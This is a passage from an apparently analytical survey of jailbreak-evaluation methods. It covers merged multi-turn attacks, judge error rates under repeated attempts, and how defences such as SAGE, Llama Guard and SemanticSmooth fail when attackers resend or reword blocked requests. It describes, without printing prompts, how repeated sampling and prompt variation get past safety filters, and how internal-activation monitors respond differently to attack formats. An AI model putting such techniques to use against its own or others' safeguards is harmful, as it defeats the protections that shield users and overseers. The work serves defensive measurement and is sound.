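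The other reversal involves Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It let through 66.1% of the conversations but only 57% to 59% of the merged messages in any one format. The figure for merged messages rises to 71.0% if a success means that at least one of the three formats got through. With equal attempts, this filter caught merged messages more often than conversations, although Ha and colleagues conclude that merged messages evade filters better.

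The saving in tokens also applies only when a single format is sent. A merged message averaged 1,096 tokens and a conversation 2,732, so sending all three formats takes about 20% more tokens than the conversation. It still requires fewer responses from the target model, three instead of the average of 5.4 in a conversation. All three of those responses are judged, whereas only the last response in a conversation is.

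*Defensive M2S* (2026), a later study of training safety filters on merged conversations, cites *One-Shot is Enough* as evidence that merged prompts often outperform the originals by up to 17.5%. Its summary doesn't mention that this is a best-of-three figure.

### A script written for another model

The human attacks come from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Testers attacked specially defended versions of Llama 3 8B, and the published dataset contains only the successful conversations. The experiments covered 283 goals, so some must appear more than once among the 537 conversations, and goals that no tester achieved don't appear at all.

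Ha and colleagues' percentages are therefore shares of the conversations that had already succeeded against some model, not of a full list of goals. If people succeed on 70% of goals and the merged versions work for 90% of those, the ASR over the full list is 63%.

These texts were selected because they had worked as conversations, which should, if anything, favor that form. But replaying them put the conversations at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues removed the models' replies before publishing the dataset. A new target has to generate its own replies, so the tester's next message responds to something a different model said. A person talking to GPT-4o would have adapted to its refusals, so a live conversation might have done better than the 71.5% that the fixed scripts achieved.

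The scoring may also have favored merging. Ha and colleagues judged only the final reply of each conversation, whereas the reply to a merged message can cover every turn. If a model gives a harmful answer at the fourth turn and refuses at the fifth and final turn, the conversation counts as a failed attack, even though the same answer inside a merged reply could count as a success.

Models may follow instructions better when given them all at once. Laban and colleagues, cited in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), found that task performance drops by 39% on average when instructions arrive over several turns. Some merged messages may have succeeded because the target understood the request better, rather than because its safety training was weaker against single messages.

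### Delivery and discovery

If a merged message works, the attack can be delivered without multiple turns. An attacker may still have needed a conversation to discover that message, and testing single messages may not be enough to establish that a model is safe.

Finding successful conversations took a lot of human time. Li and colleagues assigned up to three testers to each HarmBench goal, with 30 minutes each, and the average successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. For a set of 43 biosecurity questions, they removed the time limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. Successful attacks on these questions averaged 20.5 minutes, so even one success on every question would account for only about 15 of those hours. Most of the remaining time presumably went into failed attempts.

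A merged message inherits all this work. If finding a prompt costs D and sending it costs r, an attacker who uses it m times pays

D/m + r

per use. A reusable template can spread D over every harmful request that anyone puts into it. A merged conversation asks for one particular thing, so the attacker can only spread D over repeated uses and different target models. A tester who compares merged messages with an attack that starts from scratch is comparing r with D + r.

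The distinction also matters for detection. Li and colleagues' testers searched for attacks on defended Llama models, and Ha and colleagues then sent the results to GPT-4o. If attackers did the same, OpenAI would see the final message but not the failed attempts that led to it. Limits on repeated probing would do little against them, though the prompt would also have to work on the new model.

There is less evidence on whether testers need multiple turns to find a successful attack. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but testers could use as many as they liked, so they may not have needed the extra turns. Li and colleagues suggest a future experiment that limits testers to one message, which would test this directly.

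Trained attackers can apparently find effective prompts without a conversation in at least one setting. Nellessen and Kachman's single-message attacker did nearly as well as their conversational one. It still made many attempts during training, so the search took place across separate messages instead of within a conversation.

A training experiment by Wei and colleagues points weakly the other way. TROJail, the trained attacker from their replay tests, normally gives every message in a successful conversation equal credit for the outcome. Wei and colleagues reduced the credit for early messages that the replays had found unnecessary. Removing all of that credit raised ASR@3 in five of nine tests and lowered it in four. Keeping 10% to 30% of the credit raised ASR@3 in all nine, by 6.9 points on average. This fits the idea that early messages help an attacker find the later ones, even if the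 finished attack does not need them.

However, the results changed erratically with the amount of credit. Against Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, keeping 10% gave an ASR@3 of 95%, keeping 30% gave 78% and keeping all of it gave 86%. Random differences between training runs could produce swings like these, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much early messages help.

### The same text, whole or split

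In 2024, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* did the reverse, turning single prompts into conversations. The original prompts disguised harmful words, and the researchers split each prompt into pieces and sent them one at a time. They tested eight models and labeled 382 cases by hand. Average success was similar in the two formats, but which one worked better depended on the model.

The researchers ran each prompt only once in each format, so part of the disagreement between formats could be random. Suppose a prompt has the same chance p of succeeding either way. Among pairs of runs with at least one success, the expected share with exactly one is

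2(1 - p)/(2 - p).

With p = 2/3, this is 50%, the same as the total disagreement on Claude 3 Opus. The researchers argue that chance is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because several models showed a clear imbalance in one direction. That is reasonable, but measuring the effect of the format would have required repeated runs.

GPT-4 also understood more of the whole prompts (77%) than the split ones (59%). Among only the prompts a model understood, average success was 29% for whole prompts and 36% for split ones, a wider gap than for all prompts. This suggests that splitting could become more effective as models get better at following the pieces. But the prompts a model understands in one format may be easier than those it understands in the other, so the two averages don't compare quite the same requests.

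The format also changed how many chances a filter had to catch an attack, because the study counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged any message in it. One filter based on GPT-4 blocked every attack split across several messages but let through 52% of those sent as a single prompt. It also flagged 96% of harmless conversations built in the same way as the split attacks, so its blocking all of those attacks is little evidence that it can recognise harm.

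### Newer models and the limits of single-message tests

In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested merged prompts on newer models. They used the three original formats and two found by an automated search, with 100 prompts per format on each model. They also raised the score needed for success from 0.25 to 0.70. Averaged over the formats, success was 65% on Qwen3-235B, 64% on GPT-4.1 and 47% on Claude Sonnet 4. None of the 500 prompts succeeded on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

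These figures are averages rather than best-of-five results, so they are easier to interpret than the earlier headline figure. But the main results include no replays of the original conversations on the same models, so we can't tell from them whether merging helped or hurt. The judge also tended to give longer replies higher scores, which could favor formats that produce long answers.

The zero for GPT-5 doesn't show that the model resists single-message attacks in general. Single-prompt attacks by He and colleagues and conversational attacks by Zhang and colleagues both had some success on it, and both kinds could generate new prompts for the model they were attacking. A fixed set of test prompts can become less effective as models change, whether it uses single messages or conversations.

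*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a larger study of 14 recent models, compared the final message of an attack with the whole sequence. The attacks came from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI agent send money to forbidden recipients. The dataset includes failed attempts, so the attacks were not selected for success, and success was measured by the payments the agent made, not by a judge's opinion. Uchibeke works for the company that makes a payment check the study also evaluates, but this comparison ran without the check.

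At the three policy levels that allowed some recipients and barred others, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs. Of these, 111 came from full-sequence replays of one group of 103 related attempts that relied on forged receipts. The other 29 came from all the remaining replays, in both formats. Conversations look much more dangerous than single messages in the total almost entirely because of this one group.

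For that family, the earlier messages clearly mattered. But Uchibeke didn't merge them into one message, so their content may have been enough without the agent's replies. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) has the same gap. Its simulated users got more harmful answers by spreading an objective over a conversation than by stating it in one query, but that query contained only the objective, without the context that the conversation supplied. The result is good evidence against testing a model only with plain requests, but it doesn't show that a well-constructed single message would have failed to reveal the problem.

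Merging can also change what a safety monitor detects inside the model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measured how well a model's internal activity distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones. The signal was clearest with the full conversation and generally weaker when the conversation was compressed into one user message. A monitor that relies on this signal could therefore perform differently on the two formats, even if both get the same harmful answer from the model, so developers would need to test it on both.

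## How judge errors add up over many responses

Two scores based on equal numbers of attempts still aren't comparable if the judge misclassifies responses, and its errors can do more damage as the number of attempts increases.

### One response per goal

Suppose an attack draws one response per goal and a share a of those responses are really harmful. The judge's true positive rate t is the share of harmful responses that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts. Both kinds of response add to the measured rate:

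expected ASR = t × a + f × (1 - a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, both systems give a harmful answer half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. Yet the expected ASR is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. The judge makes mistakes equally often on both systems, but more of its mistakes on the first are false positives.

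Chouldechova and colleagues cite an example of this from an earlier study, in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made that mistake with other models.

False positives matter most when a system is fairly safe. If 1% of responses are harmful and the judge has a true positive rate (t) of 90% and a false positive rate (f) of 5%, the expected ASR is 5.9%, and about 85% of the counted successes are false. Halving the rate of harmful responses would lower the expected ASR only to 5.4%.

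A tester who knows t and f can reverse the formula:

a = (measured ASR - f) / (t - f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It gives the right answer of 50% for both systems in the example. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is close to guessing, because t - f is then close to zero. If t - f is 0.1, an error of two percentage points in the measured ASR becomes 20 points in the corrected one.

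### Many responses per goal

Take a goal that the attack never truly achieves. All k of its responses are harmless, and if the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the goal still counts as a success under ASR@k is

1 - (1 - f)^k.

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with the judge's error rate f in place of the model's failure rate. With f = 1% and k = 100 attempts, it gives 63%. With such a judge, an attack that truly achieves 10% of goals within 100 attempts would appear to achieve about 67%. Accumulated errors help explain why, in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, three judges that all reported 0% for single unmodified requests reported 100%, 80% and 50% after 100 repeats.

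Missed successes matter less as k grows. If a judge catches 75% of harmful responses and attempts at a goal produce three, the judge has only a 1.6% chance of missing all three. For large k, a low false positive rate therefore matters more than a high true positive rate, and a judge that works well for one-shot ASR may be useless for ASR@100.

Published false positive rates are usually above 1%. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, compared their judge with human labels on 279 conversation samples. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of the 157 harmless samples (9.6%) and missed 18 of the 122 harmful ones. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two human-labelled datasets. The best, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its false positive rates on the two datasets were 5.8% and 3.9%. *AI Security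 Leaderboard* (2026) reports a rate of 2.3% for a combination of three automated evaluators, based on 600 human labels.

The last two columns show the chance of wrongly counting a goal as achieved when the attack never achieves it, assuming errors are independent and equally common on all goals.

| Judge | False positive rate | 10 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 1% | 10% | 63% |
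| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| JADES, better result (Mu) | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 9.6% | 63% | over 99% |

The judge in the last row reaches 63% after ten responses instead of a hundred. These rates won't carry over exactly to other tests, because they depend on what the harmless responses look like. For example, a judge is less likely to misread responses from a model that always returns the same short refusal.

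False positives also make up a growing share of the newly counted goals as k rises. If each response to a goal has a chance p of being harmful, the share of the judge's positive verdicts on that goal that are false is

f(1 - p) / [tp + f(1 - p)].

With f = 1% and a judge that misses nothing, the chance that a counted success is false is 8% for a goal with p = 10% and 91% for one with p = 0.1%. Easy goals produce genuine successes early, so a goal's first counted success is much more likely to be false if it comes after hundreds of attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programming tasks, where software tests act as the judge. This matters in jailbreak research because the late part of the ASR@k curve is what distinguishes the competing growth laws.

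### When errors cluster

Rahman and colleagues estimate that about 95% of their reported successes are genuine. They count a run as successful if the judge reports a severe violation at any turn, and they put the false positive rate for severe verdicts at about 5%. However, their calculation assumes the judge has essentially one chance to make that mistake, when it can check up to 24 responses per goal (three tries of eight turns). If the errors are independent, a goal that the attack never achieved would have a 34% chance of being counted as a success after eight responses and a 71% chance after 24.

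The paper also corrects its average ASR of 70.6% with the one-response formula and reports a result of about 70%, but the error rates it uses give 80%. Neither figure is reliable, because those rates describe single verdicts about any violation, severe or not, while the ASR counts runs with a severe verdict on at least one turn. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, has a similar mismatch between units and treats its own correction as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

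The 71% is too pessimistic if errors cluster, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably do. Suppose the average false positive rate is 1%, but all the errors fall on a tenth of the goals, where the rate is 10%. After 100 responses per goal, the judge has wrongly counted nearly all of those goals as successes. That is about 10% of all goals, compared with 63% when the same errors are spread evenly. If the judge always gives false positives on 1% of goals and makes no other errors, false positives add at most one percentage point to ASR at any k.

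There is good evidence that errors cluster. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the false positive rate was 7.6% for chemical threats and below 3% in every other domain. Biroli's manual check of the hardest goals also suggests clustering, since nearly all the replies flagged by the lenient judge alone were harmless. Clustering limits the damage to the overall rate, but it also means that sampling more responses won't correct the verdict on an affected goal, because it mostly produces more examples of the same mistake.

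### An audit of responses marked harmful

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest human check of these errors. The study ran five attack methods on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench goals. The methods were repeated unmodified requests, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, PAIR, and best-of-N with random character changes. An automated StrongREJECT judge flagged responses as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

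The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also states that the number of responses falls steadily from score 1 to score 5, which supports the counts. Scores 1 and 2 must then cover at least two fifths of the sample, so the harmless share can't be 22%.

On this reading, people confirmed only about 22% of the judge's positive verdicts. That precision is specific to this mix of attacks and models, and attacks that generate thousands of responses may have supplied many of the false positives. The labellers were also fairly generous to the judge, because they asked whether the model was trying to comply, so a response with useless or incorrect instructions could still count as harmful.

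Schwinn and colleagues then gave four other judges 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time. Three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time overall. Changing the score at which a response counts as harmful didn't solve the problem. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

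The audit included only responses that one judge had already labelled harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. The paper's conclusion that judges do little better than a coin flip in adversarial safety tests is therefore too broad. A judge could classify 95% of all responses correctly and still do no better than chance on these. This selection probably explains much of the contrast with Mu's results, where the best judge classified 92% of responses correctly in a dataset that included refusals. The audit also cannot measure how many harmful responses the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had judged harmless.

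Still, borderline responses like these largely determine ASR@k, because one positive verdict among k responses counts as a success. On the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks compared. After Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack's responses, best-of-N had the lowest.

### Correcting for precision

Multiplying by precision makes sense when every counted goal rests on one positive verdict. If 60% of goals have one flagged response each and half of those responses are really harmful, the corrected ASR is 30%. A goal with several flagged responses is different, because only one of them has to be genuine. If each positive has a chance π of being genuine, independently of the others, a goal with K positives is a real success with probability

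1 - (1 - π)^K.

At the audit's overall precision of 22%, the chance that at least one positive is genuine is 22% for one positive, 71% for five and 92% for ten. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) corrects ASR by averaging this chance over goals, counting it as zero for goals with no positives. Schwinn and colleagues also calculate this chance and recommend collecting several positives per goal, but their headline comparison uses simple multiplication.

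The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A gets positive verdicts on 95% of goals, with ten positives per goal and a precision of 20%. Attack B gets positive verdicts on 60% of goals, with one positive per goal and a precision of 50%. Multiplying the share of goals by the precision gives 19% for A and 30% for B. The other formula gives 85% for A and 30% for B. The fall of best-of-N on Gemma is therefore convincing only if most of its counted goals had one or two positives, as they would if the attack stopped at the first positive verdict.

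Results from Beyer and colleagues show how much the choice matters on real data. Two people labelled 400 responses that the judge had marked harmful. They confirmed 59% of those from one-response tests and, in tests with many responses, 54% of those that were the only positive for their goal. The team then estimated the chance that each goal had at least one genuine success. The last column applies simple multiplication to the same results.

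| GCG with 50 responses | Uncorrected ASR | Chance of at least one genuine success | ASR multiplied by 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 73% | 70% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 62% | 35% |

One method removes three percentage points and the other removes 30 or more. Both leave Gemma looking less safe than Llama at 50 responses. With a single response, Llama looks less safe both before and after correction, so the reversal described earlier doesn't depend on the correction used.

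The one-response figures don't match the paper's stated method. The paper describes multiplying the original values by 59%, which would give 15% for Gemma and 19% for Llama, but it prints 20% and 25%, about 79% of the originals. The difference between one response and 50 therefore looks slightly smaller than it would under the stated method.

Neither correction is always right. If the judge misreads every response to some goals, all ten positives on such a goal can be false, and the independence formula will greatly overestimate the number of real successes. When goals have similar numbers of positives, the true value should lie between the two results. When the numbers differ, even multiplication can give an overestimate. Suppose one goal has ten genuine positives and ten other goals have one false positive each. Precision is 50%, but only one of the eleven counted goals is a real success.

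A tester could instead require several positives before counting a goal as achieved. With f = 1% and 100 independent responses, a goal that never succeeds has a 63% chance of at least one positive, 26% of at least two and 8% of at least three. But the stricter test would also usually reject a goal that draws one harmful answer in a hundred, and one may be all an attacker needs. It is therefore better to treat several positives as evidence of how certain a success is than to require them for success.

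### Repeated verdicts

Another option is to ask the judge about the same response several times. Monteuuis and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if the judge called it harmful ten times out of ten, and ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. With the judge's temperature at zero, ASR didn't fall at all. The repeated checks had therefore removed only the randomness in the judge's verdicts, and they would not correct an error that the judge makes every time.

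The sizes of these drops are uncertain. The paper attributes some variation to its evaluation set of ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves ASR by ten points, but calculates its confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts. Ten is more plausible, since the prompts are a subset of JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful goals. With five runs of each prompt, the margin of error for an ASR of 80% would be about 11 points for ten prompts and about one point for 1,000.

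Requiring unanimous verdicts also discards real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time has a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Under the ten-verdict rule, the ASR for Crescendo was 32% at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at a temperature of 0. Some of the lost successes may have been false, but the experiment had no human labels to show how many.

Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the ten-verdict rule while searching for attacks, accepting a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. This raised the final attack success rate under the same rule by 12 to 30 percentage points. Part of the improvement came from a larger budget, because each check used a new response from the target and the stricter search could use up to ten times as many responses per candidate prompt.

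Majority voting is less strict, but it can make errors worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of answers are correct. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are misleading, and the judge accepts each of these 75% of the time. It accepts each of the other wrong answers 5% of the time. With one verdict per answer, the false positive rate is 47%, and 56% of accepted answers are correct. With unlimited votes, the majority accepts every misleading answer and rejects the other wrong ones, so the false positive rate rises to 60% and the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 50%.

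### Agreement among judges

Using different judges can remove mistakes that are peculiar to one of them. The benefit depends on how far their errors are correlated. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ between their votes, the panel carries about as much information as

n / [1 + (n - 1)ρ]

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5, even when they are unanimous. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine were worth about two, and that adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit. Repeated votes from one model are worth even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlations for Qwen3 judges were between 0.94 and 0.97, so ten votes amount to little more than one. The same limit applies to Zhang and colleagues' three judges,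 which all ran on one model.

Safety judges share mistakes too. On some goals in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Schwinn and colleagues also measured how accurate each judge was on responses that all the other judges had misread. For the three judges mentioned above, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on these responses. It would have stayed above 50% if the judges' errors had been independent.

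Panels that rarely raise false alarms can still miss many successful attacks. The three evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 23.6% of harmful responses overall and 33% in biology, so a low ASR for a biological risk would be weaker evidence of safety than their 2.3% false positive rate suggests. The validation may also overstate the evaluators' accuracy, because its second round re-examined only the cases where they disagreed with the human labels. It could correct human errors that made the evaluators look wrong, but not errors that the evaluators shared.

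Schwinn and colleagues also propose using judges' track records to choose which goals to test. They ranked goals by how accurately the judges had assessed them and kept the best 41, which raised average accuracy to 70%. They chose the goals using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy may be lower on new responses, and a 30% error rate is still high. Dropping goals also changes what the test measures. If judges find subtle propaganda harder to recognise than violence, a test limited to the goals that are easiest to judge will provide less evidence about propaganda.

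### Human checks

The most direct correction for ASR@k is for a person to read the flagged responses for each goal and stop at the first genuine one. One confirmed response is enough to count the goal as a success, without any assumption about independence. If there are too many goals to review, the reviewer can do this for a random sample of them. Sampling individual responses is less useful, because it doesn't show whether the false positives are spread across goals or concentrated on a few.

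Checking only the responses that a judge marked as successes won't reveal the successes it missed. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, therefore audited equal numbers of judged successes and failures. It used one judge to build the dataset and another for the final scores. Human reviewers agreed with the first judge on 94% of the audited cases and with the second on 98%. All the disagreements were false positives, so about 12% of the first judge's audited successes and 4% of the second's were wrong. The reviewers checked whether an attack had produced a specific observable effect, which is easier to judge than whether a text is harmful.

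Researchers can also combine a small set of human labels with a larger set of verdicts from an automated judge. One method covered in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on that sample. The fraction is chosen to reduce random error, so it is small when the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with the human labels. For ASR@k, each labelled case should be a whole goal with all its responses.

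Human labels also contain errors. Rahman and colleagues' two annotators had an agreement score (kappa) of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but some of the judge's apparent mistakes could still be the annotators' own.

### Separating the guide from the scorer

Many attacks use a judge to decide what to try next. If the same judge also gives the final score, the attack can succeed by finding responses that the judge misclassifies. Rahman and colleagues use one judge for both purposes. They point out that its errors also change the course of a conversation, which correcting the final verdict cannot undo.

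A separate scorer can reduce the number of chances for a false positive. In Huang and colleagues' test of Generation Exploitation, for example, a scoring model passed only one of the 392 responses per goal to the judge. If a judge with a 1% false positive rate read all 392 responses, a goal for which every response failed would have a 98% chance of being counted as a success. With one selected response, the chance stays near 1%, provided the scorer and the judge make unrelated mistakes.

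When Chouldechova and colleagues compared both procedures on 49 responses per setting, using the separate selector lowered ASR only modestly. That could mean the judge made few false positives, or that both models tended to give high scores to the same bad responses. The second explanation is plausible because Huang and colleagues trained both models the same way, on different examples from the same distribution. A better test would use a final judge with different training and compare its verdicts with human labels for each attack.

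## Claims that a defence or a deployed system is safe

Companies often summarise a safeguard by the share of attacks it blocks. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model returned with a new safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful exchanges. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls "in over 99% of cases". A figure like this usually describes single attempts, but a blocked attacker can often try again.

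If 1% of attempts get through, ASR@100 could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, depending on how the successful attempts are spread over the goals. A reader therefore can't tell from the blocking rate whether a persistent attacker will nearly always fail or usually succeed.

### Failures concentrated on a few goals

Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared two defences on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. SAGE instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, while Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that screens the request first. The researchers tested each defence against the same attack, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 97 of the goals.

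| Result on Gemma-2-9B | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts stopped | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Successful attempts out of 10,000 | about 20 | about 440 |
| Goals lost within 100 attempts | 12 | 10 |
| Average successes per lost goal | about 2 | about 44 |

SAGE let through about a twentieth as many attempts as Llama Guard, but it failed at least once on twelve goals, compared with Llama Guard's ten. Nearly half of all attempts on Llama Guard's ten goals succeeded, while only a small share did on SAGE's twelve. The difference of two goals is too small to rank the defences, since a new seed alone can change SAGE's count on this model by several goals.

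The defences differ much more at smaller budgets. If the successful attacks on each defence were spread evenly over the goals it lost, an attacker limited to ten tries per goal would break about two goals under SAGE and all ten under Llama Guard. SAGE is therefore much better against an attacker who gives up early, but it may do worse than Llama Guard beyond 100 attempts. Many of the goals SAGE lost were broken only once or twice, so other goals with similar odds probably survived by luck.

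SAGE's developers reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average. The next table shows how its protection varied with the number of attempts in the main experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. This was a separate round, so the Gemma figure differs slightly from the one above. The third column gives the highest ASR@100 possible at the given one-shot rate.

| Model protected by SAGE | One-shot ASR | Highest possible ASR@100 | Measured ASR@100 | Goals with a practically useful answer |
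|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 99% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 83% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 20% | 15% | 1% |

On Gemma, the measured rate is close to the maximum, so the failures were spread widely across goals. On Qwen, it is far below the maximum because a few goals accounted for most of the failures. The one-shot rates could not have shown this difference.

The last column counts only goals where at least one answer gave operationally useful details. On Llama and Qwen, these are about a third of the goals lost. The column is a lower bound because the judge graded severity only for answers it had already marked as harmful, but it is probably closer to what a developer needs to estimate real damage.

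Another defence, SemanticSmooth, made attacks less reliable but did not prevent many of them. It paraphrases the request five times and takes a majority vote. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the share of successful attempts from 50% to 33%, but the number of goals the attacker achieved within 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93. The result on Qwen was similar, though on Gemma the number fell from 97 to 54. A test that allowed one attempt per goal on Llama or Qwen would show the defence stopping a third of successful attacks, but an attacker could make nearly all of them succeed by trying again. The experiment also gave SemanticSmooth an unrealistic advantage, because its internal checker saw the undisguised request.

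### Defences whose verdict changes from one attempt to the next

SAGE is particularly vulnerable to repeated attempts. The model writes its safety assessment and its answer in a single reply, so the assessment is also randomly sampled. An attacker can resend a blocked request unchanged and get a new assessment as well as a new answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured this by lowering the target model's temperature from 1 to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness. Lowering the temperature also affects the answers, so they did the same on undefended models as a control. The table gives the number of goals lost within 100 attempts before and after the change.

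| Defence | Source of the verdict | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 96 → 83 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 |
| SAGE | target model, in the same reply as its answer | 59 → 16 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 |
| LLM Self Defense | target model, in a second call | 88 → 43 | 97 → 77 | 58 → 31 |
| SelfDefend | separate model at temperature zero | 21 → 13 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | separate classifier | 9 → 6 | 9 → 7 | 10 → 9 |

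Removing the randomness eliminated 73% to 100% of the goals lost under SAGE, compared with 12% to 24% without a defence. It eliminated 19% to 38% under SelfDefend, which prompts a separate model with nearly the same question. The pattern was weaker on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, where the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend could have been due to chance.

Part of this result follows from how the defences work. SelfDefend's verdicts already came from a model at temperature zero, so changing the target's temperature couldn't affect them. The size of SAGE's drop is the informative part. After subtracting the control's drop from SAGE's, the remainder was still 1.9 to 6.8 times the control's drop across the four models.

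Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate call with a fixed verdict. They didn't measure how much delay or computation this adds, or how many requests it wrongly refuses. Wrong refusals matter in any comparison of defences, because a filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score if they weren't counted.

An attacker facing a fixed verdict can also change the prompt. If someone sends the same prompt 100 times to a system with a fixed classifier, the model may get 100 chances to answer, but the classifier has effectively been tested only once. When the wording varied with each attempt on Llama 3.1 8B, the number of goals lost under Llama Guard rose from 13 to 57. Under SAGE it rose from 67 to 74, which could be chance. Comparing two defences at 100 attempts each is therefore fair only if the attacker may also vary the prompts. The comparison on Gemma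 used a fixed prompt for each goal, which favoured Llama Guard.

### What a clean result shows

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. The method compares two hypotheses about how often a model fails: an unacceptable rate p_u and a lower, acceptable rate p_s. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing no failures in n trials under the first hypothesis, divided by the chance under the second:

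[(1 - p_u) / (1 - p_s)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither rate, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. The odds of the higher rate against the lower after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass it without a failure 59% of the time, which is 0.77 times as often as a model with a failure rate of 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a probability of about 44% after the model passes.

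A test with no failures is much more informative when the failure rates being compared are higher. For example, 138 prompts without a failure are enough to halve the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5%.

| Rates compared | Prompts to cut the odds by 2 | by 10 | by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

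Which column to use depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires evidence that cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. Existing test sets are large enough, or nearly so, for a 1% failure rate, but far too small for rare catastrophic failures.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. At the 0.1% rate, one failure in 520 prompts has a ratio of 1.54, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than a clean result. At 1%, the clean result is the stronger evidence, but both results then favor the safer hypothesis, because the higher rate predicts about five failures and the lower one between two and three. Kaur's finding doesn't show that a clean test can cancel out a known failure.

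A test with no failures can also put an upper limit on the failure rate. Zero failures in 520 independent prompts means, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate per attempt is below 0.57%. This does not rule out frequent success by persistent attackers. If the rate were that high and the same for every goal, an attacker with 100 attempts per goal would succeed on 44% of goals.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that the absence of observed failures in OpenAI's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

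### Attacks that work equally well on safe and unsafe models

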